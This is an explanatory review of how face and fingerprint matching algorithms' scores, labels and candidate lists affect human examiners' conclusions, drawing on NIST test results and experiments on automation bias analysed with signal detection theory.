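# How algorithmic advice changes examiners' conclusions in face, fingerprint and other biometric comparison

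## How examiners and matching algorithms share a decision

Biometric comparison means deciding whether two samples of a bodily trait, such as face photographs, fingerprints, iris images or voice recordings, come from the same person. Police laboratories compare marks from crime scenes with suspects' fingerprints, and border agencies compare travellers' faces with their passport photographs. Two samples from the same person are called a mated pair, and two samples from different people are called a non-mated pair.

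An examiner is a trained professional who compares samples in detail and may testify to the conclusion. A reviewer checks an algorithm's output quickly, often with little or no training in comparison. Both increasingly work on material that an algorithm has already searched, ranked or scored. The effect on their conclusions depends a good deal on what each person sees and in what order.

### From two samples to a score

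A face recognition algorithm reduces each of two images to a template, a set of numbers that represents the face, and computes a similarity score for the two templates. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, developers train the underlying neural network on labelled images, adjusting it so that the score rises for images of the same person and falls for images of different people. Fingerprint algorithms also extract and compare templates.

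The system turns a score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold that somebody has set, and it declares a match if the score reaches that threshold. The false match rate is the share of non-mated pairs that reach the threshold, and the miss rate is the share of mated pairs that fall short of it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the miss rate, so whoever sets it is choosing between more false matches and more misses.

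The main public tests of these algorithms come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that a similarity score is not the probability that two samples match. Each developer picks its own scale, which might run from 0 to 1 or from 300 to 10,000, and the scale can change from one version to the next. A reviewer who takes a score of 80 out of 100 to mean an 80% chance of a match is mistaken.

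A dispute over Amazon's Rekognition software shows how much the threshold matters. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran the software at its default threshold of 80% and reported that the software matched 28 members of Congress to other people's mugshots. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for police work. The ACLU answered that a dangerous default with little guidance was itself the problem.

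### Verification and search

In one-to-one verification, the system compares one new sample with one stored sample, as when a passport gate checks a traveller's face against the passport photograph. In a one-to-many search, it compares the new sample, called the probe, with every record in a database. Search is harder because each record adds another chance of a false match.

A false match rate of one in a million is a strict setting for verification. If the comparisons were independent, searching a database of 1.6 million people that does not include the person in the probe would produce at least one false match with a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,600,000, or about 80%. To reduce that chance to 0.3%, the operator would need a false match rate of roughly one in 530 million per comparison, and so a much higher threshold.

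Many searches use no threshold. In an investigation, the system returns a candidate list of the most similar records in ranked order, and a person decides whether any of them is a match. An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) works this way on latent prints, the partial and often distorted marks that fingers leave on surfaces. The list is never empty, so if the true source is not in the database, the person sees only other people's records, selected because they resemble the probe.

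### How accurate current algorithms are

NIST continuously tests face verification algorithms on several kinds of image. The vendor Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026) summarises the results as of 19 October 2026, with one algorithm for each developer. Neurotechnology has its own product in the test, but the figures below are for the median developer and the best competitor, which did better than Neurotechnology in every row.

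| Images compared | False match rate | Misses, best | Misses, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots, 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photograph and border webcam image | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with head angles 45° or more apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border webcam images | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
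| Border webcam image and kiosk image | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

(For mugshots the Federation of American Scientists reports the same miss rate, one in 500, but at a false match rate of one in a million.)

Twelve years of ageing or a turned head barely reduces the accuracy of the best algorithms. They are still less accurate on kiosk images, because no attendant supervises the capture, many faces tilt downwards, and some are partly out of frame. The median column matters as much as the best one, since an agency may well own an algorithm nearer the median.

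None of the six conditions resembles a still from a shop's security camera. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) tied its low error rates to cooperative subjects photographed by an attendant, and that caution still applies. Researchers lack large collections of poor images with known identities, so nobody has comparably firm figures for the images police often search with. Error rates, especially false match rates, also differ between demographic groups.

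In face searches against 1.6 million mugshots, the best algorithm missed the right person about once in 2,000 searches, according to a 2025 figure given by the Federation of American Scientists. At the same threshold, about one search in 300 for an absent person produced a false match. In August 2026, the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had placed first in most scenarios of a newer NIST round, which included a gallery of 12 million people. It gave no error rates for mugshots, only a fall of more than 40% in its own errors on border images since its 2025 entry.

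The accuracy of latent print searches depends even more on the material. NIST's *Evaluation of Latent Friction Ridge Technology (ELFT)* (2026) reports results for an algorithm from the vendor Innovatrics that NIST finished testing on 27 July 2026, with about 1.6 million other people in the database. The algorithm failed to put the right person or finger at the top of the list for 1.7% of 516 prints from FBI casework, 3.0% of 5,257 prints from the US Department of Defense, 10.2% of 49 prints from the FBI Laboratory and 25.1% of 2,272 prints from a government-run fingerprint capture challenge. Even with 100 candidates listed, the right person was still missing for 21.5% of the prints from the capture challenge.

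The gap probably comes partly from how each set was built. FBI examiners had confirmed the source of every FBI print, so that set contained only prints that someone had managed to match. In the capture challenge, the organisers knew whose fingers they had recorded, so difficult prints could stay in the set as long as certified examiners thought them fit for searching. The 1.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to what happens when an examiner submits a new, unsolved mark.

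Algorithms also differ in accuracy. NIST (2026) ranks the Innovatrics algorithm first of 22 on 285 of the FBI casework prints. It put the right finger first in 99.3% of searches, compared with 96.1% for the tenth-placed algorithm, from IDEMIA. Examiners had marked features on these prints, possibly with an algorithm's help, but adding their marks to the image did not improve the leading algorithm's result. When NIST supplied the marks without the image, the share of searches in which that algorithm failed to put the right finger first rose from 0.7% to 21%. With the best software, examiners therefore contribute less to the search than they used to, and mostly judge its results.

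### How examiners reach a conclusion

Most latent print examiners follow a procedure called ACE-V, for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. In the analysis, the examiner studies the latent print on its own and decides whether it has enough detail to be worth comparing. They note the overall pattern, the core at its centre, the deltas where ridges from three directions meet, and the minutiae, which are the points where a ridge ends or splits. In the comparison, the examiner sets the latent beside a print from a known person and checks whether these features agree in kind, position and direction. In the evaluation, the examiner chooses identification, exclusion or inconclusive. A second examiner then verifies the result.

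People recognise faces as wholes, without effort, but do it much less reliably with strangers than with people they know. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) note in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* that facial examiners train themselves out of relying on this overall impression and compare individual features instead. Examiners often express their conclusion as a degree of support. In a 2018 study, NIST and its university partners asked 87 facial examiners to rate on a seven-point scale how likely it was that two images showed the same person. Reviewers at a checkpoint usually have neither the training nor the time to compare faces feature by feature.

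"Inconclusive" means that the examiner has made the comparison and found too little to support an identification or an exclusion. A finding that a print is unsuitable, by contrast, ends the work before any comparison. Inconclusive results complicate error rates because they can be included in the total or left out. Suppose an examiner sees 100 mated pairs, identifies 60, wrongly excludes 10 and calls 30 inconclusive. The error rate can defensibly be given as 10% of all the pairs or 14% of those with a definite answer. An algorithm's advice could move many pairs into or out of the inconclusive group without changing the number of errors, and a study that counted only errors would find no effect.

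### Four ways to share the decision

In the most common arrangement in police work, the algorithm selects what the examiner sees. An AFIS search narrows a database of millions to a handful of candidates. The examiner still draws the conclusion, but the algorithm determines which comparisons take place, and the wrong candidates are unusually similar to the print being searched. The list usually does more than select candidates, because its order also hints at the answer. To study selection on its own, Edakoth and colleagues showed 801 volunteers non-mated pairs that commercial algorithms had falsely matched. The volunteers did not know what the algorithms had decided.

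A system can also show its answer before the person judges. A border officer may see "match" on a screen and then compare the two faces. This is quick and lets the officer concentrate on doubtful cases. But nobody, including the officer, can know what the officer would have concluded without the prompt. Measuring its influence requires an experiment in which other people judge the same pairs without seeing it.

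If the examiner commits to a conclusion before seeing the algorithm's result, they may then revise it. The record holds both judgements, so a supervisor or researcher can check how often examiners changed their minds and in which direction. But the examiner has to do a full comparison every time, and may discount good advice after just committing to a conclusion.

Finally, the person and the algorithm can judge separately, and a formula can combine their answers. Researchers call this fusion, and the simplest version puts both judgements on one scale and averages them. Because neither influences the other, fusion can improve the final decision without changing the examiner's own conclusion. Teamwork researchers, whose vocabulary Edakoth and colleagues borrow, call this pooled work and distinguish it from sequential work, in which the person must wait for the algorithm to finish. Results from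 pooled work are weak evidence of how a reviewer will behave when the screen already shows "match".

### Sensitivity and criterion

Algorithmic advice can help examiners distinguish mated pairs (two samples from the same source) from non-mated ones. It can also make them more likely to answer "same" for any pair. A count of correct answers mixes these two effects, but signal detection theory, a statistical method used in psychology, separates them.

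Let H be the share of mated pairs to which a person answers "same", and F the share of non-mated pairs that get the same answer. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a person distinguishes same-source pairs from different-source pairs, and is 0 for someone who guesses. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person needs before answering "same". A negative c means the person leans towards "same". Both formulas assume that the person's impressions of likeness follow two bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of pair.

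In an invented example, a person judges pairs first unaided and then with an algorithm's answer on the screen. The last row is based on the assumption that an answer of "different" shifts the person's judgment exactly as much as an answer of "same" does.

| Situation | "Same" to mated pairs | "Same" to non-mated pairs | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Algorithm returns "same" | 90% | 35% | 1.67 | −0.45 |
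| Algorithm returns "different" | 65% | 10% | 1.67 | +0.45 |

For the middle row, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.35) is −0.39, which gives d′ = 1.67 and c = −0.45. The person is now more willing to call a pair mated, so they correctly accept more mated pairs but also wrongly accept more non-mated ones. Their ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart has not changed.

The advice may still have been useful. Suppose the algorithm is right about 90% of pairs of either kind, and its mistakes are no more common on pairs this person finds hard. Over all the pairs, the person answers "same" to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 65% = 87.5% of the mated ones and, by the same reasoning, to 12.5% of the non-mated ones. Overall d′ rises from 1.68 to 2.30, although the person sees nothing new in the images. The algorithm alone would score 2.56, so the person's involvement makes the result worse. If a coin toss replaced the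 algorithm, the shares would be 77.5% and 22.5%, and overall d′ would fall to 1.51. The result therefore depends heavily on whether an experimenter calculates d′ separately for each kind of advice or over all the pairs together.

When people rate their certainty on a scale, researchers can place the cut between "same" and "different" at several points. Edakoth and colleagues use six cuts on a seven-point scale, so "I am not sure" counts as "same" under some and "different" under others. Plotting H against F for every cut gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. The area under this curve (AUC) is the chance that a random mated pair gets a higher rating than a random non-mated pair, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The unaided person in the example would score about 0.88.

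Automation bias means giving an automated system's output more weight than its reliability warrants, so a shift in criterion alone does not prove it. If half of all pairs are mated and both errors are equally serious, a person with this sensitivity who sees "same" from the 90% accurate algorithm should adopt a criterion of about −1.3. The person in the example, at −0.45, gives the algorithm too little weight. If "same" comes from the coin toss instead, the right criterion is 0, and a criterion of −0.45 shows automation bias. In a criminal case, a false identification is usually more serious than a miss, so the criterion should be stricter in both situations.

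Contextual bias occurs when case information that is irrelevant to the comparison, such as a suspect's confession, influences the examiner's conclusion. An algorithm's score, by contrast, is relevant to whether the samples match, but it comes from the same two images the examiner compares. If the score influences the examiner's conclusion and a court then treats the score and the conclusion as separate findings, the court counts part of the evidence twice.

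## Experiments that give people random or false algorithm answers

When a person agrees with an accurate algorithm, they may have followed its answer or reached the same one from the images themselves. To tell which, experimenters make up the algorithm's answers. They show one pair of faces to two groups of participants, with the label "same" for one group and "different" for the other, so a difference between the groups' judgements must come from the label. If the labels are random, participants who move their judgements towards them cannot become more accurate on average.

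Participants don't know that the algorithm's answers are random or false, and it is reasonable for them to give a computer's answer some weight. If their conclusions shift towards the algorithm's answer, that is not by itself evidence of automation bias. Experiments with accurate answers are needed to test whether a real algorithm would help people.

### Labels that are usually right

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, modelled their task on the electronic gates at British airports, where an officer monitors the gates' decisions on a screen and can overrule them. They ran three experiments, each with 30 students at the University of Kent and 210 pairs of faces. Each pair consisted of a student identity card photograph and a portrait taken in even lighting. Only 15 pairs were non-mated, because impostors are rare at a border.

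A coloured label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, the label was right on 60% of the pairs, wrong on 20% and "unresolved" on 20%, so a "same" or "different" label was right three times out of four. Fysh and Bindemann rotated the labels across 15 versions of the task so that the wrong labels did not always appear beside the same pairs.

In the first experiment, the researchers told the students to ignore the labels. In the second, they said that most labels were correct but some were wrong, and asked the students to check each pair carefully, which is closer to an officer's job. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

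| Instruction and type of pair | Right label | Unresolved | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels, mated | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels, non-mated | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check the labels, mated | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check the labels, non-mated | 70% | 69% | 48% |

So the students could not fully ignore the labels, and they relied on the labels more when they had to check them. The last row shows the worst result for border control, where the students recognised 48% of the non-mated pairs as non-mated when the label wrongly read "same", against 69% when the label was unresolved. In the second experiment, however, they still overruled 15% of the correct "same" labels and 30% of the correct "different" ones.

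In the third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann tried to build trust. They removed all wrong labels from the first 140 pairs and told the students after each of the first 70 whether their answer was correct. When the wrong labels returned in the last 70 pairs, accuracy on mated pairs was 25 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a right one, and accuracy on non-mated pairs was 39 points lower.

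The evidence that reliable gates make officers this much worse at catching a rare failure is weak. Each student saw only one wrongly labelled non-mated pair in that last block, so one of the two figures in the 39-point comparison comes from just 30 judgements. Accuracy with wrong labels was significantly lower than in the first experiment but not significantly lower than in the second, which is the fairer comparison because the instructions were the same.

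### Random labels from a computer or a person

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) used labels that gave no information about whether a pair matched. They recruited 376 paid volunteers in Maryland and excluded 33 who misjudged pairs of celebrity faces. The rest judged 12 pairs on paper with no time limit. Half the pairs showed the same person, and the researchers used a commercial algorithm's scores to select difficult pairs. A control group of 120 saw no labels. The others read that either a computer or a person had already judged each pair. Half of this group saw every pair labelled "same person", and the other half saw every pair labelled "different people".

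The volunteers answered on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. If every answer above "I am not sure" counts as "same", volunteers who saw the "same" label judged 72% of mated pairs and 25% of non-mated pairs to be the same person. With the "different" label, the figures were 66% and 17%, and in the control group they were 70% and 19%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, as one would expect when half the labels are correct and half are wrong.

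Switching the label changed ratings by an average of 0.39 points, and the change was statistically significant for six of the 12 pairs. The effect matched the full step described in the paper's abstract only around the middle of the scale, where switching the label had the same effect as moving the cutoff between "same" and "different" by one answer.

Labels influenced the volunteers almost equally whether they thought a computer or a person had produced them. Switching the label changed the share of non-mated pairs they accepted by 8.7 percentage points when they thought it came from a computer and 8.3 points when they thought it came from a person. Yet when Howard and colleagues asked about trust beforehand, 18% of those asked about other people said they did not trust them to identify someone, compared with 8% of those asked about computers. If an unknown person's opinion has the same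 effect as a computer's, the influence is not limited to automation. A second examiner who learns the first examiner's conclusion before verifying it may well be influenced too.

### Masks and stated accuracy

Labels might matter more when people can see less of the face. Barragan, Howard and colleagues tested this in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022), using the same 12 pairs and random labels from an invented algorithm. In their first study, 49 members of the public judged the pairs without labels or masks, 51 judged them with labels only, and 50 judged them with labels and a digital mask over the lower part of one face in each pair.

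Without masks, the criterion (c) was 0.21 lower after a "same" label than after a "different" one. Howard and colleagues found a similar difference of 0.22, but the difference in this smaller group was not statistically significant. With masks, the difference was 0.45. Reviewers accepted 33% of masked non-mated pairs when the label was "same" and 13% when it was "different". Masks also made reviewers less accurate, but they were just as confident on average as the group that saw faces without masks.

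In a second study, Barragan and colleagues told one group that the algorithm was right 65% of the time and another that it was right 95% of the time, and printed that figure beside every pair. Both groups saw masked faces, and the labels were still random. The study had 497 participants, 163 of them in a control group with neither labels nor masks. The criterion shifted by 0.16 in the 65% group and 0.25 in the 95% group.

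Barragan and colleagues conclude that awareness of errors reduces the influence of the labels, since both figures are well below 0.45. But the 0.45 comes from 50 people in a different study. To test the claim, the second study needed a group that saw masks and labels without an accuracy figure, and it had none. It is also a little odd that an accuracy figure of 95% would make the labels less influential. That would make sense if people had assumed the algorithm was practically infallible, but nobody measured this.

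From the stated accuracies, we can calculate how far reviewers who believed them should have shifted their decision criterion. Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity (d′) of 1, about what these reviewers achieved with masked faces, and regards both kinds of error as equally serious. Half the pairs are mated. If the algorithm is right with probability p, the best criterion is −ln[p/(1 − p)]/d′ after it answers "same" and +ln[p/(1 − p)]/d′ after it answers "different". The best shift between the two answers is therefore about 1.2 for a 65% algorithm and 5.9 for a 95% algorithm, whereas the reviewers' actual shifts were 0.16 and 0.25.

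Afterwards, participants mostly gave estimates of the algorithm's accuracy that agreed with the figure they had read. If the algorithm had been that accurate, they would have given its labels far too little weight, but the labels were in fact worthless and deserved none. Participants' trust also fell during the task, even though they received no feedback. The share who said they would trust an algorithm to identify a person fell from 69% before the task to 53% in the 95% group and 45% in the 65% group, presumably because the labels kept contradicting what they saw.

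### Scores and criminal records in a mock police search

Police face searches return several candidates, often with a score and sometimes with personal details. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) compared the two kinds of information. The 149 participants were US adults recruited online, who did not need experience comparing faces. In each of two mock searches, they saw a surveillance image of a real suspect and three candidates that a face recognition program had supposedly found. The researchers had in fact collected the candidates through reverse image searches and presumed them innocent. Participants rated each candidate's similarity to the suspect from 1 to 7, then either chose one as the culprit or answered "none of them".

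In one search, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, they randomly assigned biographical notes that described one candidate as recently paroled after similar crimes, one as already in prison at the time of the crime, and one as a former member of the Coast Guard. The last column gives each candidate's share of the choices, excluding participants who picked no one.

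| Information beside the face | Mean similarity rating | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores clearly affected the ratings (partial η², a measure of effect size, was 0.10) but not whom people chose. The biographical notes had a small overall effect on the ratings that was just short of significance (partial η² = 0.02, p = 0.058), although the candidate with the criminal record got a significantly higher rating than the Coast Guard veteran. People also chose the candidate with the criminal record about twice as often as either of the others.

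Stewart and Kukucka predicted that a high score would also make people more likely to choose a face, but it did not. They still write in their discussion that both contextual bias and automation bias impeded the searches. That claim is too strong for automation bias, because the random scores changed how alike people said two faces were but not whom they accused.

The results also don't establish that criminal records bias judgements more than scores do. All the faces in the score search were White and all those in the biography search were Black, while 69% of the participants were White. People find it harder to compare faces from another racial group, and extraneous information tends to influence harder judgements more. Stewart and Kukucka acknowledge that the difference between the two searches might therefore come from the race of the faces, the type of information or both. The scores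 were also close together and all fairly high, so participants may have read them as three good matches.

The ratings also don't separate the effect of the score from the effect of position. The faces appeared in random order, but the first candidate on the page always had a score of 98 and the last always had 84, so people may simply have rated the first face they saw more generously. Real candidate lists also put the highest score first, so the result may still describe what happens in practice.

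Most participants failed the attention check, which showed them six statements about the candidates they had just seen and asked them to select the true ones. Stewart and Kukucka had planned to exclude anyone who made two or more mistakes, but only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer, so they kept everyone. Inattention usually weakens an effect, so they argue that the true influence is larger than the one they measured. Inattention may also explain why being in prison at the time, a perfect alibi, did not protect a candidate. Some participants probably noticed that the candidate had been in prison but missed the date. But if so few participants remembered what was on the screen, the finding that scores did not affect their choices is weak evidence that scores are harmless.

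The culprit was never among the candidates, so every choice was an error. In the score search, 74% of participants chose someone, and in the biography search, 57% did. Without mated pairs, nobody can calculate sensitivity or tell whether the information would have helped people find a culprit who was present. Rank did affect identifications in an earlier experiment with fingerprint examiners and shuffled AFIS lists, so the lack of an effect here may not apply to other settings.

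Ng's (2024) doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, also found that showing people numbers had little effect. Thirty-six online participants judged pairs of faces with labels that were sometimes wrong. On mated pairs wrongly labelled "different", they were right 57% of the time, compared with 55% when Ng added the algorithm's dissimilarity score for the pair.

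### Do labels reduce sensitivity or shift the criterion?

Fysh and Bindemann suggested that students who had come to trust the labels might attend to them instead of the faces. If so, labels should reduce sensitivity. Howard and colleagues argued that people look just as closely at the faces and only shift their criterion.

To answer this, we have to sort the responses by which label was shown. The first table sorts them by whether the label was correct, and a person who leans towards every label will do better with correct labels and worse with wrong ones, even if the labels don't change how well they see the faces. The values below for Fysh and Bindemann are calculated from their group averages, using the unresolved pairs in place of pairs without a label.

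| Experiment | d′, no label | d′, "same" | d′, "different" | Shift in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fysh and Bindemann, ignore labels | 1.04 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| Fysh and Bindemann, check labels | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Howard and colleagues | 1.39 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.22 |
| Barragan and colleagues, no masks | 1.56 | 1.74 | 1.66 | 0.21 |
| Barragan and colleagues, masks | – | 0.67 | 1.19 | 0.45 |
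| The same, stated accuracy 65% | – | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| The same, stated accuracy 95% | – | 0.90 | 1.09 | 0.25 |

The criterion moves towards the label in every row. Sensitivity goes up in some rows and down in others, with no pattern. Howard and colleagues also compared the AUC, which differed by less than 0.02 between conditions. So the evidence favours a shift in criterion over a change in sensitivity.

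The row for masks without a stated accuracy stands out because d′ was much lower after "same" than after "different". This gap is probably noise, since the confidence intervals overlap and the gap was small or absent in the larger study with the same masked faces. It could also arise if people's impressions of mated and non-mated pairs vary by different amounts, because d′ then changes whenever the criterion does.

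A small loss of sensitivity remains possible, because Howard and colleagues gave each person only 12 pairs and their intervals include a drop of 0.1 or 0.2. They also did not test the situation that prompted the attention hypothesis, a run of 140 pairs with no wrong labels. People may well stop looking properly after hours of correct answers, and a 15-minute questionnaire would not detect that.

A shift in criterion also doesn't show whether the person sees the faces differently. If a "same" label made all faces look slightly more alike, the rates of correct and incorrect acceptance would change exactly as they would if the person saw no difference but required less similarity to accept a match. Howard and colleagues place the bias at a higher level of decision-making, but d′ and c can't establish that. The similarity ratings in Stewart and Kukucka's study may reflect a change in perception,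 but people can also adjust a rating without seeing anything differently.

Cues other than an algorithm's answer have similar effects. In *Understanding the document bias in face matching*, placing the photographs inside a simple identity card frame lowered participants' criterion by 0.21, from 0.15 to −0.06, with no significant change in d′. The frame gave no information about whether the faces matched. In the study by Howard and colleagues, a "same" label lowered the criterion by only 0.11 compared with no label. The two studies used different people and faces, but an algorithm's answer does not seem to be unusually influential.

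### From volunteers to examiners

Untrained volunteers are a reasonable stand-in for reviewers, many of whom also have no training in comparing faces. In Barragan and colleagues' studies, volunteers took 10 to 14 seconds per pair on average, which is closer to the pace of a checkpoint than of a laboratory. But they had nothing at stake, unlike a border officer who could wrongly detain a traveller.

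The volunteers are a poor stand-in for examiners, who take far longer and can report that the evidence is inconclusive. In these experiments, "I am not sure" counted as "different" or was not an option. The experiments show that a label can influence a judgement of faces even when a person tries to ignore it. They do not measure the size of the effect in examiners, and its direction might differ too if examiners respond to doubt by reporting no conclusion.

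Natural ability to recognise faces has not so far been found to protect people from the influence of suggested answers. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) showed 195 online participants short corridor videos. Some videos were followed by a statement that the person in the video did or did not match a face the participant was about to see. The statements influenced participants' answers, and those with better scores on a face memory test were no less affected. However, only one participant scored high enough to count as a super-recogniser, so the study provides little evidence about the exceptionally able people whom some police forces recruit.

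Ng tested 17 facial examiners, three facial reviewers, two police investigators and six professionals in other roles, along with 28 novices of similar age and gender. Participants judged each of 40 pairs, then saw a label and could change their answer. Half the labels were wrong. With correct labels, the professionals were right 95.4% of the time and the novices 87.5%. With wrong labels, these figures fell to 71.8% and 68.2%, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. The professionals still followed wrong labels, even though they had reported trusting the labels less than the novices did and had given their own answer before seeing each one.

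The professionals' d′ was 2.93 with right labels and 1.21 with wrong ones, which Ng reads as a loss of sensitivity. But this comparison again sorts the answers by whether the label was right. A shift in criterion alone would raise d′ by the full size of the shift when labels are right and lower it by the same amount when they are wrong, so a shift of 0.86, half the difference, would produce both values. The corresponding shift for novices is 0.62. This assumes that the wrongly labelled pairs were no harder than the rest, and the groups were small. Still, the comparison gives no evidence that professionals are less easily swayed than novices.

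The other obstacle to applying these results is that the errors were planted. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, object that real algorithms do not err at random. People and algorithms tend to find the same pairs difficult, so a real false match is likely to involve two faces that the reviewer would also confuse. A volunteer who rejects a random "same" label on two fairly distinguishable faces therefore has an easier task than an officer checking an impostor whom the gate has accepted. Barragan and colleagues concede that modern commercial algorithms made no errors on any of their pairs. They called for tests on actual errors, which Edakoth and colleagues have since carried out.

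## Experiments that give people an accurate algorithm's answers

To test whether a real algorithm would make reviewers more accurate, researchers give people answers that are nearly always right and then let them decide. They compare the results with those of people working alone and of the algorithm alone. In almost every experiment, people who saw the algorithm's answers did better than people who didn't, but they have hardly ever done better than the algorithm itself. The participants were members of the public or students, not examiners.

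### How much weight an accurate answer deserves

Suppose an algorithm gives the right answer on 92.3% of mated pairs and 92.3% of non-mated pairs. It is then about 12 times as likely to answer "same" for a mated pair as for a non-mated one (0.923/0.077). If half of all pairs are mated, the odds are about 12 to 1 that its answer is right. If both kinds of error are also equally serious, a person should overrule the algorithm only when the evidence from the faces favors the opposite answer by more than 12 to 1.

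Few people can get that much evidence from two photographs of unfamiliar faces. If someone is right 65% of the time alone, the odds that their answer is correct are less than 2 to 1. Their strongest impressions are better evidence than that, and the bell-curve model behind d′ can estimate how often those impressions would justify overruling the algorithm. The estimates here assume that the person finds the algorithm's errors no harder than other pairs. If this person used the advice ideally, they would be right 92.3% of the time, the same as the algorithm alone. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 93.4%, and someone who is right 93% of the time would reach 97.0%. So an average volunteer could hardly improve on a good algorithm, even with ideal use of its advice.

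The odds also depend on how rare non-mated pairs are. If one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor, a "different" result from this algorithm means only a 1.2% chance that the traveller is an impostor. The honest travellers whom the algorithm wrongly rejects far outnumber the impostors, so an officer who overrules most of these rejections will usually be right. Most experiments use equal numbers of mated and non-mated pairs, so an average person in them should hardly ever overrule a good aid.

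### Five experiments with strong and weak aids

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, ran five experiments with a total of 608 online volunteers in the UK. Each volunteer judged 84 pairs of faces without an aid and then another 84 of similar difficulty. Half the pairs showed the same person. In the second set, most volunteers saw the aid's answer below the faces, while a control group saw only that the aid was "offline".

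The real algorithm, a neural network from the University of Surrey, was right about all 168 pairs. To create errors, Carragher and Hancock reversed its answers on the pairs whose similarity scores were closest to the threshold. The algorithm had come closest to getting these pairs wrong, so the reversed answers imitate real errors better than randomly chosen ones would. In the last experiment, the researchers chose the errors by how difficult people found the pairs.

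The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column is the calculated accuracy of a person who keeps their own answer when the aid agrees and tosses a coin when it disagrees. When the two disagree, exactly one is right, so the calculated accuracy is halfway between the person's accuracy without the aid and the aid's accuracy.

| Aid | Aid alone | People alone | People with aid | Coin toss |
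|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, accuracy stated | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| The same, with similarity scores | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% | 86.9% |
| Slightly weaker, accuracy stated | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% | 84.7% |
| The same, accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| Wrong on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Wrong on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% | 83.5% |
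| Poor, accuracy stated | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% | 64.4% |
| Poor, accuracy not stated | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% | 65.4% |

Every good aid raised accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points, while accuracy in the control groups hardly changed. But even though people knew that the aid was right 97.6% of the time, no group with a good aid did as well as the aid alone, and none did better than a coin toss would have done.

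With the poor aid, people did much better than chance because they mostly ignored its answers, even when the researchers told them only that it would be right on "most" pairs and gave them no feedback. So people can notice that an aid is wrong almost half the time, but they are much worse at judging how far to rely on one that is nearly always right.

In the first experiment, the aid was right about 82 of the 84 pairs, and the average participant was right about 70. That participant must have overruled at least 12 correct answers, and at best could have corrected two wrong ones. Participants did not reliably correct those either. Wrong answers from the aid lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points on mated pairs and 15 points on non-mated pairs, compared with people who judged the same pairs alone. (These two figures are rough, because only four pairs in the whole experiment ever had a wrong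 answer.)

In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues compared the same data with statistical models of how two decision-makers might combine their judgements. According to Mueller and colleagues, the results matched some of the least efficient models, which agrees with the coin-toss calculation.

The last experiment gave people their best chance of beating the aid. In one version, the aid was wrong on eight pairs that people working alone get right about 96% of the time. If participants had judged those eight pairs equally well and followed the aid on the rest, they would have scored more than 99%. Carragher and Hancock predicted that participants would at least beat the aid. Instead, participants scored 82.9%. The aid's wrong answers lowered their accuracy even on the eight easy pairs, but most of the loss came from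 overruling the aid when it was right. The average participant overruled at least six of its 76 correct answers, plus one more for each of the aid's errors they corrected.

### Why people overrule right answers and accept wrong ones

Carragher and Hancock's participants judged different pairs with and without the aid, so the results do not show which answers each person changed. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, recorded two answers from each participant for every pair. They showed 78 pairs, half of them mated, to 129 people in the US. The faces disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants then answered "same" or "different" and rated their confidence as "guess", "probably" or "definitely". Next they saw the aid's answer and could revise their own, but could not look at the faces again.

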